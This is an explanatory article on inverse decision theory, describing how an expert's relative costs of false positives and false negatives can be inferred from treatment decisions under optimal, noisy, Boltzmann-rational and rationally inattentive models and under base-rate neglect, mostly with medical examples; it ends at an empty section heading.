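# Inferring an Expert's Error Costs When the Expert Makes Mistakes

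## What does an expert's yes-or-no decision reveal about the cost of errors?

Inverse decision theory is a method for inferring from a person's decisions how bad they consider one kind of mistake compared with another. It uses decisions and probabilities to solve for the costs of errors, whereas ordinary decision theory uses costs and probabilities to compute the best decision. The method developed in medicine, where researchers can often estimate how likely a patient is to be ill but struggle to quantify the harm of treating a healthy person or missing a sick one.

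*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) illustrates the problem with an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The patient's records and test results rarely settle whether the patient is having one. The doctor may treat a patient who is not having a heart attack, which is a false positive, or send home a patient who is, which is a false negative. An observer who later reads her files can see what she knew and what she did. The observer wants to find out how much she minded each kind of mistake, which the files don't record.

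We could ask her, but doctors' answers are often hard to use. Most emergency providers regard a miss rate below 1% as acceptable, according to *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*. That target doesn't show how bad they think a miss is compared with an unnecessary treatment, and a doctor could meet it by treating everybody. *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* reports an answer that came closer to such a comparison. About 300 general practitioners would tolerate at most 50 unnecessary referrals for each patient with an acute coronary syndrome, the family of conditions that includes heart attacks.

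### From four costs to one

The emergency doctor can treat or not treat a patient who may or may not be ill, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose the doctor assigns them the following harms, in arbitrary units.

| | No heart attack | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| She does not treat | 0 | 28 |
| She treats | 2 | 10 |

A heart attack does 10 units of harm even when she treats it, so those 10 units have no bearing on her choice. Her choice affects only the difference within each column. Needless treatment adds 2 units, and failing to treat a real heart attack adds 18. Dividing each by their sum, 20, gives 0.1 for a false positive and 0.9 for a false negative.

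The first of these numbers is the loss parameter, c: the cost of a false positive once the two error costs add up to 1. A false negative then costs 1 − c. Write C₁₀ for the cost of acting when action was not called for, C₀₁ for the cost of failing to act when it was, and C₀₀ and C₁₁ for the costs of the two correct decisions. Then

c = (C₁₀ − C₀₀) / [(C₁₀ − C₀₀) + (C₀₁ − C₁₁)].

Laidlaw and Russell prove that this step loses no information relevant to the decision. For any decision rule, the expected loss under the four original costs equals a times the expected loss under c, plus b, where a is the sum of the two differences (20 in the example) and b is the average harm that no decision could avoid. Since a and b are the same for every rule, the same rule is best under both descriptions. As long as a correct decision is better than an incorrect one in both columns, c lies strictly between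 0 and 1.

An observer can learn from a doctor's decisions how she weighs one error against the other, but not how large the harms are to her. If all four harms were ten times as large, c would be the same and she would make the same decisions.

The "cost" c also depends on how well the expert believes a treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a preventive drug with a 1% risk of a serious side effect, which they take to be as harmful as a heart attack. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, treatment is worthwhile at a risk of 10% or more. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, treatment is worthwhile at 5% or more. The doctor's values are the same in both cases, but her c halves because the drug works better, or because she believes it does.

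### The threshold rule

Let q(x) be the posterior probability that action is called for: the true probability of a heart attack, given everything observable about patient x. If the doctor treats, she goes wrong only when there is no heart attack, so her expected loss is c(1 − q). If she does not treat, she goes wrong only when there is one, and her expected loss is (1 − c)q. Treating is at least as good when

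c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q.

Multiplying out gives c − cq ≤ q − cq, and cancelling cq leaves c ≤ q. So the best rule is to act if q(x) ≥ c and otherwise to leave the patient alone. The two options tie at q = c. A decision maker's decision threshold is the probability at which she switches from not acting to acting. An optimal expert is one who knows q(x) and always takes the decision with the lower expected loss, so her threshold equals the loss parameter c.

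The same subtraction shows how much a wrong decision increases the expected loss. Treating instead of not treating changes the expected loss by c − q. If a doctor with c = 0.1 sends home a patient at q = 0.6, her expected loss is 0.5 higher than if she had treated the patient. At q = 0.11, it is 0.01 higher.

A threshold of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, so a false negative counts nine times as much as a false positive. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. This doctor accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, and should therefore biopsy anyone whose risk is above 10%. In general, at a threshold of c, a false negative counts as much as (1 − c)/c false positives. If the general practitioners' limit of 50 unnecessary referrals per case applies to the least risky patients they refer,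 it implies a threshold of 1/51, or about 2%.

By 2021, the threshold formula had long been standard in medicine, where it comes from the work of Pauker and Kassirer. In machine learning, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives predictions from a matrix of costs in the same way. Calculating a threshold with the formula, however, requires somebody to supply the costs, and the result can be far from the threshold clinicians name. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed attempts to find the probability of tuberculosis at which a doctor should start treatment. Thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and of the drugs were around 2–3%, while those that clinicians simply named were 20–50%. A threshold of 2.5% implies that a missed case is as bad as 39 needless treatments, while a threshold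 of 50% implies that it is as bad as one. This wide gap is a good reason to look at the treatment decisions doctors actually make.

### Bracketing the threshold

If the doctor is an optimal expert, the observer only has to collect the inequality that each of her decisions implies about c. If she treats a patient at probability q, then c ≤ q, and if she doesn't, then c > q.

Suppose she leaves three patients untreated, whose probabilities are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, and treats three others at 0.13, 0.40 and 0.90. Only two of the six decisions are needed to set the limits on c. The riskiest patient she left untreated shows that c is above 0.08, and the safest patient she treated shows that it is no higher than 0.13. For this doctor, a false negative is therefore between 6.7 and 11.5 times as bad as a false positive. Every value of c within these limits fits her decisions equally well. A new patient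 at 0.10 would narrow the range whichever way she decided, but the observer would learn nothing from one at 0.60, because she would treat that patient under every remaining value of c.

The probabilities in this procedure are the observer's own calculation from the evidence in the files. The doctor need never state one.

Medical researchers were deriving thresholds from clinicians' choices long before the term "inverse decision theory" was in use. *Comparing Aggregate Estimates of Derived Thresholds for Clinical Decisions* (1986) addresses how to compare such thresholds statistically between groups of clinicians. In a more recent study, summarised by de Rooij and colleagues, researchers gave clinicians hypothetical cases of possible tuberculosis in patients with HIV, varied the probability of disease at random, and estimated thresholds from the choices. The treatment threshold was 3.4% for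 an unstable hospital patient and 79.6% for a stable one. The higher threshold would mean that a needless treatment is about four times as bad as a missed case. So c depends on the type of decision, and an observer who pooled the stable and unstable patients would get a value that described neither group.

Laidlaw and Russell make use of this sensitivity. An observer can split a doctor's decisions by a patient attribute, such as insurance status, and estimate c for each group. A difference between the estimates is evidence that the doctor applies different standards to the groups.

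### How many decisions it takes

The bracket closes as cases accumulate, and for an optimal expert Laidlaw and Russell work out how fast. The observer picks any estimate of c that is consistent with all the decisions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the truth, provided that the number of decisions m satisfies

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε).

The logarithm is natural. ε is the largest error in c that the observer will tolerate, and δ is the tolerated chance of a larger error. p_c measures how dense the cases are near the threshold. The proportion of cases with q within ε above c must be at least p_c ε, and so must the proportion within ε below c. If the probabilities of the doctor's patients were spread evenly from 0 to 1, p_c would be 1.

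The proof uses the bracketing argument, which applies once the sample contains one patient within ε below the threshold and one within ε above it. A single patient falls outside the upper window with probability at most 1 − p_c ε, so all m patients fall outside it with probability at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−m p_c ε). The formula for m makes this at most δ/2. The same bound holds for the lower window, so the probability that either window is empty is at most δ.

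With ε = δ = 0.05 and p_c = 1, the observer needs about 74 decisions. With p_c = 0.1, as few as one patient in 200 may fall in each window, and the observer needs about 740.

A cleverer method could reduce the number of decisions needed by at most a constant factor. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that if m is smaller than log(1/(2δ)) / (8 p_c ε), every estimation method has some decision problem on which it errs by ε or more with probability greater than δ. For the same two settings, this lower bound is about 6 decisions and about 58. The proof uses two experts, one with c slightly below 0.5 and one with c slightly above, and a caseload in which nearly every case is certain. The experts disagree only about the few cases in between. Until one of those cases turns up, their records are identical, so no method can tell them apart. The number of decisions known to suffice is about 13 times the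 number known to be necessary, but both grow in the same way as cases near the threshold become rarer or the observer asks for more precision.

An error of 0.05 in the estimate of c is substantial for many medical decisions. If the true c is 0.1, a false negative is 9 times as bad as a false positive, but an estimate of 0.05 would make it 19 times as bad, and an estimate of 0.15 would make it less than 6 times as bad. To get the ratio to between about 8 and 10, the observer needs ε = 0.01, which takes about 370 decisions when p_c is 1 and about 3,700 when it is 0.1. When one error is much worse than the other, c is close to 0 or 1, and the theorem's absolute precision makes the result look better than it is.

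How often a doctor meets borderline patients depends on the caseload and the doctor's threshold. Fewer than 10% of emergency patients with chest pain turn out to have an acute coronary syndrome. The average of q, each patient's probability of having the syndrome, must equal that share, so at most a fifth of patients can have a q of 0.5 or more. A doctor with a threshold near 0.02 may well meet patients close to it every day, but an observer could wait a long time to see a doctor with a threshold of 0.5 meet one.

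### Why obvious cases are no use

Now suppose that every patient's test results are conclusive, so that q is always 0 or 1. The doctor treats every patient with q = 1 and none with q = 0. From this the observer learns only that c > 0 and c ≤ 1, which was known at the start. Here c is not statistically identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it. Laidlaw and Russell show that for any ε below a quarter, any estimation method and any sample size, there is some c for which the estimate is off by ε or more at least half the time.

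Two everyday cases with no uncertainty are a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease and a defendant against whom the evidence is irrefutable. People who disagree deeply about freedom and public health would all let the traveller go. If he had a few symptoms and no test, they would disagree about whether to quarantine him. Uncertainty can therefore make people's preferences easier to infer. Earlier researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a related field that infers goals from behaviour, had supposed that the observed person's uncertainty would make inference harder.

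The observer needs cases close to the threshold, which are not necessarily the most uncertain ones. Uncertainty is greatest for a patient at q = 0.5, but a doctor with c = 0.02 and a doctor with c = 0.3 will both treat her, so the observer can't tell them apart from this decision. This is why the formula uses p_c rather than a general measure of uncertainty.

### Where the method came from

Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006), who gave inverse decision theory its name, studied screening for precancerous lesions of the cervix in *Inverse decision theory*. Losses in this setting are hard to specify because they combine money with patients' health. The researchers had no series of individual decisions with which to bracket the losses, but they did have a widely accepted screening protocol. They asked which losses would make that protocol the best available strategy, and found a region in the space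 of possible losses.

An earlier conference abstract, *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2004), gives some of the numbers. Under the standard of care, a woman first has a Pap smear, a laboratory check of cells from the cervix. If it is positive, she has a colposcopy, an examination under magnification. If that is positive, she has a biopsy, and if the biopsy is positive, she is treated. The researchers took the accuracy of the tests from the literature and from a sample of 624 women, assumed that this sequence was optimal, and worked backwards through it. Comparing the standard with the alternatives gives linear inequalities that the costs must satisfy. For example, skipping the biopsy and treating every woman with a positive colposcopy is better when the net loss from treating a healthy woman is less than 1.4 times the incremental cost of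 a biopsy. If the standard is optimal, that loss must therefore be at least 1.4 times the incremental cost of a biopsy.

They also found a lower bound of 0.0862 on the ratio of costs to benefits. If that ratio is the cost of a false positive over the cost of a false negative, c is at least 0.079, and a missed lesion is at most 11.6 times as bad as a needless treatment. This bound is much looser than a bracket around one doctor's threshold, because a single protocol gives only one inequality for each alternative it is compared with.

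In 2006 the team reported evidence in favour of the standard of care. A year later, in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis* (Davies, Cox and colleagues, 2007), the same five researchers concluded that the standard was probably not optimal and that a confirmatory biopsy for every patient with a positive Pap smear would be better. They also described two uses for the method. If the strategy is optimal, an analyst can learn about the losses from it. If it is not, the analyst can find the losses that would have made it optimal and judge whether they are reasonable. The decisions alone cannot show whether the strategy is optimal, so an odd-looking c could reflect either what doctors value or a mistake they made.

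### What the optimal expert has to get right

The theorem about 74 decisions avoids that dilemma by making several assumptions about the doctor. She has to know q(x). If she believes that a patient at 10% is at 20%, she will treat people she would send home if she knew their true risk. She has to use all the evidence in the file, although Laidlaw and Russell go on to study experts who consider only part of it. She must also never slip, because the bracket is calculated as if she intended every decision. If she otherwise treats every patient from q = 0.1 upwards, a single absent-minded discharge at q = 0.6 leaves no value of c that fits. Finally, she has to minimise expected loss, and psychologists and economists have good reason to doubt that people do.

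The observer must also estimate q(x) for every case from data, because in practice nobody knows the true distribution of patients and outcomes. The inference requires that the expert choose between only two options. In the tuberculosis study, the unstable hospital patients with a treatment threshold of 3.4% had a second threshold of 23%, above which it made sense to treat them without waiting for a laboratory test. An observer who saw doctors ordering tests at 15% and recorded "did not treat" would conclude that c was above 0.15, more than four times the 3.4% threshold.

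Laidlaw and Russell prove that small departures from these assumptions can do a great deal of damage. For example, two doctors, one with c = 0.45 and the other with c = 0.55, might both treat every patient from 0.45 upwards. This rule is optimal for the first doctor. The second treats some patients she should leave alone, but each of these mistakes adds only c − q, which is never more than 0.1, to her expected loss. If few patients fall in that range, her total loss is barely above the minimum. Both doctors make the same decisions, so an observer cannot tell them apart, however many cases are added. This difficulty is inherent in the method because the observer learns the most from cases near the threshold, where an expert also loses the least by making a mistake. Besides knowing that an expert is nearly optimal, the observer therefore needs an expert model, which is a specific assumption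 about how costs and evidence lead to decisions. The simplest way to allow for mistakes is to assume that they happen at random.

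## What happens to the inferred costs when the expert's errors are random?

Suppose the emergency doctor has c = 0.1 and occasionally slips, deciding on the right action but then doing the opposite for reasons unrelated to the patient. As before, she leaves patients at 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 untreated and treats patients at 0.13, 0.40 and 0.90. In one slip, she also discharges a patient at 0.60 untreated, so no threshold fits all seven decisions.

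The observer could choose the threshold that conflicts with the fewest decisions. Any threshold above 0.08 and up to 0.13 conflicts only with the discharge at 0.60, and every other threshold conflicts with at least two decisions, so this method gives the same bracket as before the slip. Alternatively, the observer could choose a threshold that reproduces the number of patients the expert treated, which was three of the seven. Exactly three patients are at or above the threshold only if it lies between 0.13 and 0.40, a range that excludes the true value.

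Suppose the doctor flips any given decision with probability s, where s is below a half. At the true threshold c, the observer's predictions disagree with a share s of her decisions, and more data doesn't change this. If the observer moves the threshold away from c, the predictions change for the cases in between and disagree with a share 1 − s of those decisions. If m is the proportion of all cases that lie in between, the total disagreement is s + (1 − 2s)m. This is smallest when m is zero, so with enough cases near the threshold the method finds c. The observer doesn't need to know s in advance, because the share of disagreements that remains is an estimate of it.

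Matching the overall rate of acting fails because slips in the two directions don't cancel out. An expert with c = 0.8 whose cases have q spread evenly from 0 to 1 should act in 20% of them. If she flips 10% of her decisions, she acts in 90% of those cases (18% of the total) and 10% of the rest (8% of the total), or 26% altogether. An expert who never slipped would act that often with a threshold of 0.74. The observer would therefore conclude that the expert considers a false positive 2.8 times as bad as a false negative, when she actually considers it 4 times as bad.

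For evenly spread cases, the rate-matching estimate is c + s(1 − 2c), so slips move it towards 0.5. The error is greater for an expert with c = 0.1, whose estimate becomes 0.18, making a false negative appear 4.6 times as bad as a false positive instead of 9 times. An observer who has the individual cases has no reason to match the rate. In the first example, a threshold of 0.74 fails to match 14.8% of the decisions, while a threshold of 0.8 fails to match only 10%. But an observer who knows only how often a hospital treats and how risky its patients are can do little except match the rate.

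### Errors that depend on the stakes

A constant slip rate of 10% implies that the doctor sends home one in ten of the patients who are certainly having a heart attack. Laidlaw and Russell consider this unrealistic, and laboratory evidence supports them. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an experiment by El-Gamal and Grether in which students saw six balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and chose the cage they thought more likely. The students knew the mix of balls in each cage and the chance of each cage being used, so the researchers could calculate the true posterior probability for every trial. Both errors were equally bad, so c was 0.5. The constant-slip model fitted best with the students guessing 38% of the time, and so choosing the wrong cage 19% of the time however strong the evidence. It still fitted poorly, especially in the easy trials, where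 the posterior was close to 0 or 1.

A more plausible expert makes fewer mistakes when a mistake would cost more. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses better options more often, with log-odds proportional to the difference in expected loss. (The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is a half.) Acting lowers the expected loss by q − c compared with not acting, so

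ln[P(act) / (1 − P(act))] = β(q − c),

and solving for the probability of acting gives

P(act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(q − c))).

The rationality parameter β sets how sharply the expert responds to the difference. At β = 0 she is equally likely to choose either option in every case, and as β grows she approaches the optimal expert. Here is how often a doctor with c = 0.1 would treat patients at various probabilities, under two values of β and under constant slips.

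| True probability q | β = 10 | β = 50 | Constant 10% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.7% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 38% | 8% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 99% | over 99.9% | 90% |

With β = 10, the doctor sends home only about one in 8,100 of the patients who are certainly having a heart attack, which is better than one in ten. But she also treats 27% of the patients who certainly aren't having one. The model produces this odd asymmetry because the cost assigned to needless treatment is only 0.1, and it doesn't account for cases that are easy to judge even when an error would do little harm.

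Several fields arrived at this formula independently. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) lists as precedents a 1959 axiom by the psychologist Duncan Luce, a 1974 derivation by the economist Daniel McFadden, and the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, where β corresponds to inverse temperature. Luce assumed that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on the other options available. Under this assumption, each option has a value, and people choose it with probability proportional to the exponential of that value.

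McFadden's decision maker instead adds a random error to the value of each option and picks whichever then looks best. The formula follows if the errors have an extreme value (or Gumbel) distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell. Matějka and McKay point out in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why errors should have this distribution. The inferred costs do not depend much on it, however. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes the variant with normally distributed errors, which gives a curve of a slightly different shape. At q = c the two options are equally good and an error is equally likely to favor either one, so the expert still acts half the time.

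The Boltzmann model is now the usual way to link goals to behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning. Developers also use it to fine-tune language models such as ChatGPT from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers assume that people choose the better answer more often when its advantage is larger.

### Estimating β and c together

An observer who knows q for every case can estimate β and c with logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Here the log-odds are β(q − c) = βq − βc, so the slope is β, and c is minus the intercept divided by the slope.

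Suppose a doctor treats 27% of her patients at q = 0.05 and 73% of those at q = 0.15. The log-odds of treatment are about −1 and +1. They rise by 2 while q rises by 0.1, so β is 20. They pass through zero at q = 0.1, the crossover point where the doctor treats half the time, so c is 0.1. Random errors flatten the curve of treatment rate against q, but the crossover stays at c whatever the value of β. The method of fewest disagreements also works here, because it picks the point where acting becomes more common than not acting. Rate-matching remains unreliable. For evenly spread cases with β = 10 and c = 0.1, it gives a threshold of 0.13. An observer who fixes β in advance instead of estimating it may also get c wrong.

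Noise makes precision more expensive. A decision at probability q contributes β²P(1 − P) to the statistical information about c, where P is the probability of acting. Averaged over evenly spread cases, this comes to about β per decision, as long as c is not too close to 0 or 1. The standard error of the estimate after m decisions is then roughly 1/√(βm). With β = 20, the observer needs about 1,900 decisions to be 95% sure of being within 0.01 of c, whereas about 370 are enough for an optimal expert. To halve the error, the observer needs four times as many decisions from a Boltzmann-rational expert but only twice as many from an optimal one. The optimal expert switches abruptly, so a single case on each side can pin the threshold down. The Boltzmann-rational expert switches gradually, and the observer has to estimate proportions. (Constant slips are less of a problem in this respect, because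 they leave an abrupt jump at c.)

The Boltzmann model can produce an estimate of c even when the caseload has no uncertainty, where an observer can learn nothing about c from an optimal expert's decisions. Suppose that every patient is either certainly ill or certainly well, and that the doctor treats 5% of the healthy ones and misses 1% of the ill ones. The log-odds of treating are −2.94 at q = 0 and 4.60 at q = 1, which gives β = 7.5 and c = 0.39. This estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the doctor makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If her error rates are fixed at 5% for healthy patients and 1% for ill ones, for reasons unrelated to costs, the same record is compatible with every value of c. An observer should put little weight on an estimate of c that depends on mistakes in obvious cases.

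A low estimate of β can mean that the doctor is careless or that the decision matters little to her. If she considered all the harms ten times as large and her random errors stayed the same size, c would be unchanged but β would be ten times as large. Mu and colleagues had the same problem in the bingo experiment. They could not separate the size of the random error from the size of the reward for a correct answer, because only the ratio of the two affects the choices. They estimated less noise for the students who were paid than for those who weren't, but this may only mean that the paid students cared more.

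Estimating doctors' treatment thresholds was an early application of the regression. Plasencia and colleagues used it on yes-or-no treatment decisions in the early 1990s. Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, extended it to doctors who may answer that they are unsure. They showed glaucoma specialists 50 simulated patients with raised eye pressure, which can lead to glaucoma. A published formula gave each patient's five-year risk of glaucoma, but the doctors saw only the risk factors, such as age and corneal thickness. Boland and Lehmann defined each doctor's threshold as the risk at which the doctor was equally likely to recommend treatment or recommend against it.

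The average threshold for 56 doctors was 23%. If this is their c, they regard a missed case as about 3.3 times as bad as a needless treatment. But the average is somewhat misleading because a few doctors had very high thresholds. Three of them never recommended treatment, so their curves had no crossover. The researchers assigned each of these three a threshold halfway between the highest risk among the simulated patients and 100%. The most common thresholds were between 10% and 20%, close to the 10% from a formal decision analysis and the 15% that experts had proposed.

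Boland and Lehmann ran a separate regression for each doctor, which matters because pooling the answers can make disagreement between doctors look like random error. Suppose that each specialist had a sharp threshold and that only the thresholds differed. The share of specialists recommending treatment would still rise gradually with risk. Given the spread of thresholds that Boland and Lehmann found, the curve near its crossover would resemble that of a single doctor with β of about 13, even though no specialist had made an error. *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds* used the answers of 200 clinicians to draw curves of this type for the United States and Switzerland. For a possible acute coronary syndrome, the probability at which clinicians began treatment without further tests was 76% in the United States and 58% in Switzerland. The slope of each national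 curve can reflect disagreement among clinicians as well as inconsistency within each of them.

### An expert who pays for attention

So far we have assumed that the expert knows q but acts on it unreliably. Her decisions can also look random because she hasn't read the patient's whole file. Files take time to read, and a busy doctor has to decide how long to spend reading each one.

Matějka and McKay analyse a "rationally inattentive" decision maker, the economists' term for someone who handles this problem as well as possible. She starts with a belief about the range of cases she is likely to meet. She then chooses what to find out about the case in front of her, and how thoroughly. The cost of this information is proportional to how much it reduces her uncertainty, measured by entropy, so it is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she has to ask. Finally, she takes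 the action that looks best given what she has learned.

Let λ be the cost of a unit of information, on the scale on which the two error costs add up to 1, and let P be the proportion of all her cases in which she acts. With two actions, Matějka and McKay's central theorem implies that

ln[P(act) / (1 − P(act))] = (q − c)/λ + ln(P / (1 − P)).

The first term on the right is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ. The second depends on the expert's overall rate of acting, and it moves the crossover point from c to

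c + λ ln((1 − P) / P).

Suppose c = 0.3, attention costs 0.1, and the expert acts in a tenth of her cases. The shift is 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22, so the crossover point is about 0.52. She considers a false negative 2.3 times as bad as a false positive, but an observer who equates the crossover point with c would conclude that she considers false positives slightly worse.

The doctor in this example still cares about missed heart attacks. Most of her patients don't need treatment, so she presumes that the next one doesn't either, and checking thoroughly enough to catch every exception would take more effort than it is worth to her. Whenever she treats someone, her estimate of the probability of a heart attack, based on what she has read, is at least 0.3. Her threshold looks higher to the observer, who knows everything in the file.

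The overall rate of acting depends on the caseload and the cost of attention, so the crossover point can move while the expert's values stay the same. The doctor's rate would be 10%, for example, if 9.7% of her patients were at q = 0.8 and the rest at q = 0.05. She would treat 94% of the first group and 0.9% of the second. (A Boltzmann-rational doctor with c = 0.3 and β = 10 would treat 99% and 8%.) If she moves to a hospital where half of the patients are at 0.8, her overall rate rises to 54% and her crossover point falls to 0.28. If she moves instead to a clinic where fewer than about 0.6% of patients are at 0.8, she does best to stop reading files and treat nobody, and the observer can learn almost nothing about c.

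The extra term disappears when P is a half. Matějka and McKay show that this happens when the decision maker has no reason to favour either action before looking into the case, and present this result as a new foundation for the Boltzmann formula. This condition rarely holds for a doctor, a judge or a security guard, who usually know which action is normal.

An observer who knows that the expert is rationally inattentive can correct for the shift. The slope of the regression gives 1/λ and the records give P, so in the example the observer subtracts 0.22 from 0.52 and recovers c = 0.3. But the observer can't tell from the decisions alone whether to make the correction, because a Boltzmann-rational expert with c = 0.52 and a rationally inattentive expert with c = 0.3 would make the same decisions, with the same frequencies, in this caseload. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau,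 Melo and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general result. With a suitable measure of information costs, a rationally inattentive person facing a fixed range of cases can reproduce the choices of any model in which people add random errors to the values of their options.

Data from a second caseload would help distinguish an inattentive expert from a Boltzmann-rational one, because only the inattentive expert's crossover point moves when the share of serious cases changes. Records of what the expert looked at would also help, because they contain evidence about effort that a list of yes-or-no decisions lacks. *Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) studies experts who order tests one at a time before they commit to a diagnosis. Its method uses the tests chosen, the moment of stopping and the diagnosis to infer how the expert weighs accuracy against delay and the cost of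 testing.

### Random models and consistent mistakes

Laidlaw and Russell object to Boltzmann-type models because people's mistakes are often systematic, and these models represent only random errors around the right answer. In the Boltzmann model, two patients with the same q have the same chance of treatment. But suppose a doctor never looks at heart tracings. Half of her patients at q = 0.4 are at risk because of their tracing and half because of their blood pressure, and she always treats the second group and never the first. The observer sees her treat 50% of patients at q = 0.4 and concludes that this is her threshold, where she chooses at random. In fact she is completely consistent, and no values of β and c describe her choices.

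One response is to keep the model but trust some decisions less than others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) do this in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* for the human judgements that developers use to train language models. They note that a single fixed β treats every departure from a person's preferences as uniform noise. Their method has a language model estimate how likely each judgement is to reflect a cognitive bias, such as clinging to a first diagnosis, and uses a lower β when a bias is more likely. When β is close to zero, either choice is about equally likely whatever the person prefers, so the judgement has almost no influence on the result. They tested the method on questions designed to provoke biases, with three biased answers for every sound one. The resulting models favoured biased answers less often than models trained in the usual way.

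This is a useful safeguard, but I would not call it a solution to the problem of inferring c.

The researchers generated the biased preferences artificially, and the method works only if the judge can already recognise a biased answer. An observer of the doctor would need someone who could identify her biased decisions. Discarding those decisions would leave fewer cases, and it would not show which way the bias had pushed the rest.

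The case for the Boltzmann model is mainly practical. It has two parameters, which any statistics package can estimate. It gives every decision some probability, so a single slip never rules out a value of c. It also predicts fairly well in simple tasks. Mu and colleagues compared models of the bingo choices using the Akaike information criterion, a score that falls as fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better. The constant-slip model scored 3912 with four parameters. A Boltzmann model in which the students knew the true posterior scored 3604 with one.

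Lotteries are a harder test of the Boltzmann formula. *A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) compared models on people's choices between 9,831 pairs of lotteries. Several of the models gave each lottery a value and used the formula to turn the values into choice probabilities. Their typical error in predicting the share of people choosing a lottery in new pairs was 14 to 15 percentage points, compared with about 11 points for two models that let the decision rule vary with the problem. The weakness seems to be the formula's assumption that only the difference between two values matters. Rigid assumptions about value do not explain the gap, because one of the Boltzmann models used a neural network that could learn almost any way of valuing a lottery.

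However, Seror's data combine many people's choices, and Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, shows how this can make a sound model of individuals look wrong. In one snack experiment, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time. One Boltzmann-rational person who chose this way would pick KitKat over Fruit Snacks at least 84% of the time, because the difference in value would be even larger, but the participants did so only 61% of the time. This could happen if some people always prefer chocolate and others always prefer fruit. In this experiment and another on judgements of images, Si found that differences between people were enough to explain the violations of the model's predictions. Some of the Boltzmann model's poor performance on lotteries may have the same cause, and Seror acknowledges that the data cannot separate variation within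 people from variation between them.

Even in the bingo experiment, some of the error was systematic. When Mu and colleagues changed their model to allow for students misjudging the probabilities, its score improved from 3604 to 3554, and a statistical test firmly rejected the simpler model. The students gave too much weight to the balls they saw, relative to the initial chance of each cage, so their choices varied randomly around a distorted estimate of q.

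## How do biased judgements of probability shift the inferred costs?

A doctor who studies a patient's test results but forgets how rare the disease is makes the same mistake as the students in the bingo experiment. Suppose she never slips and weighs the two errors as she says she does. She acts when her believed probability, r, reaches c. The observer calculates the true probability, q, from the files, sees that she starts to act when q reaches t, and uses t as the estimate of c. This estimate is wrong if r differs from q at that point.

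The size of the error is easiest to see in odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. If an expert judges the odds of disease to be twice their true value in every case, she starts to act when the true odds are half what they should be. The observer's estimate of how bad she considers a false negative relative to a false positive is then twice too high.

### Forgetting how rare the condition is

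By Bayes' rule, the true odds depend on the base rate π, which is the share of all cases in which the condition is present, and on the likelihood ratio LR, which is how many times as common the evidence is among people with the condition as among people without it:

q/(1 − q) = [π/(1 − π)] × LR.

Base-rate neglect means leaving out the first factor, as if the condition were as likely as not before any evidence came in. The expert's believed odds are then just LR, and she acts when LR reaches c/(1 − c). Putting that value into Bayes' rule gives the true odds at which she starts to act:

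t/(1 − t) = [c/(1 − c)] × [π/(1 − π)].

Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a doctor who ignores this base rate considers the two errors equally bad, so c = 0.5. She treats as soon as the evidence favours the disease, which is at LR = 1. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the probability of disease, so the true probability at that point is still 10%. The observer therefore infers that c = 0.1 and that she considers a false negative nine times as bad as a false positive. For a condition that affects 1% of patients, the same doctor would seem to consider a false negative 99 times as bad.

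Most people probably neglect the base rate only in part. If the doctor gives the logarithm of the base-rate odds half the weight it deserves, she starts to treat at true odds of 1 to 3, and a false negative appears three times as bad as a false positive. A change of caseload would reveal the bias, whether the neglect is partial or complete, because her true threshold rises towards 0.5 as the condition becomes more common. A rationally inattentive doctor's crossover point falls instead, because she is readier to act where serious cases are common.

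Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 American primary care practitioners, most of them doctors, a question of this type. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. The practitioners had to estimate the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease. Their median answer was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people, one ill person and about 50 healthy ones test positive.

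Base-rate neglect would produce that answer, since the likelihood ratio is 20 and odds of 20 to 1 are a probability of 95%. But a practitioner who repeated the test's 95% specificity would give the same answer, so we can't tell from the answer which mistake was made. Either way, a doctor who believed the figure and treated the patient would seem to consider a missed case at least 50 times as bad as a needless treatment, even if she in fact considered a needless treatment ten times as bad as a missed case.

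### What clinicians believe about their patients

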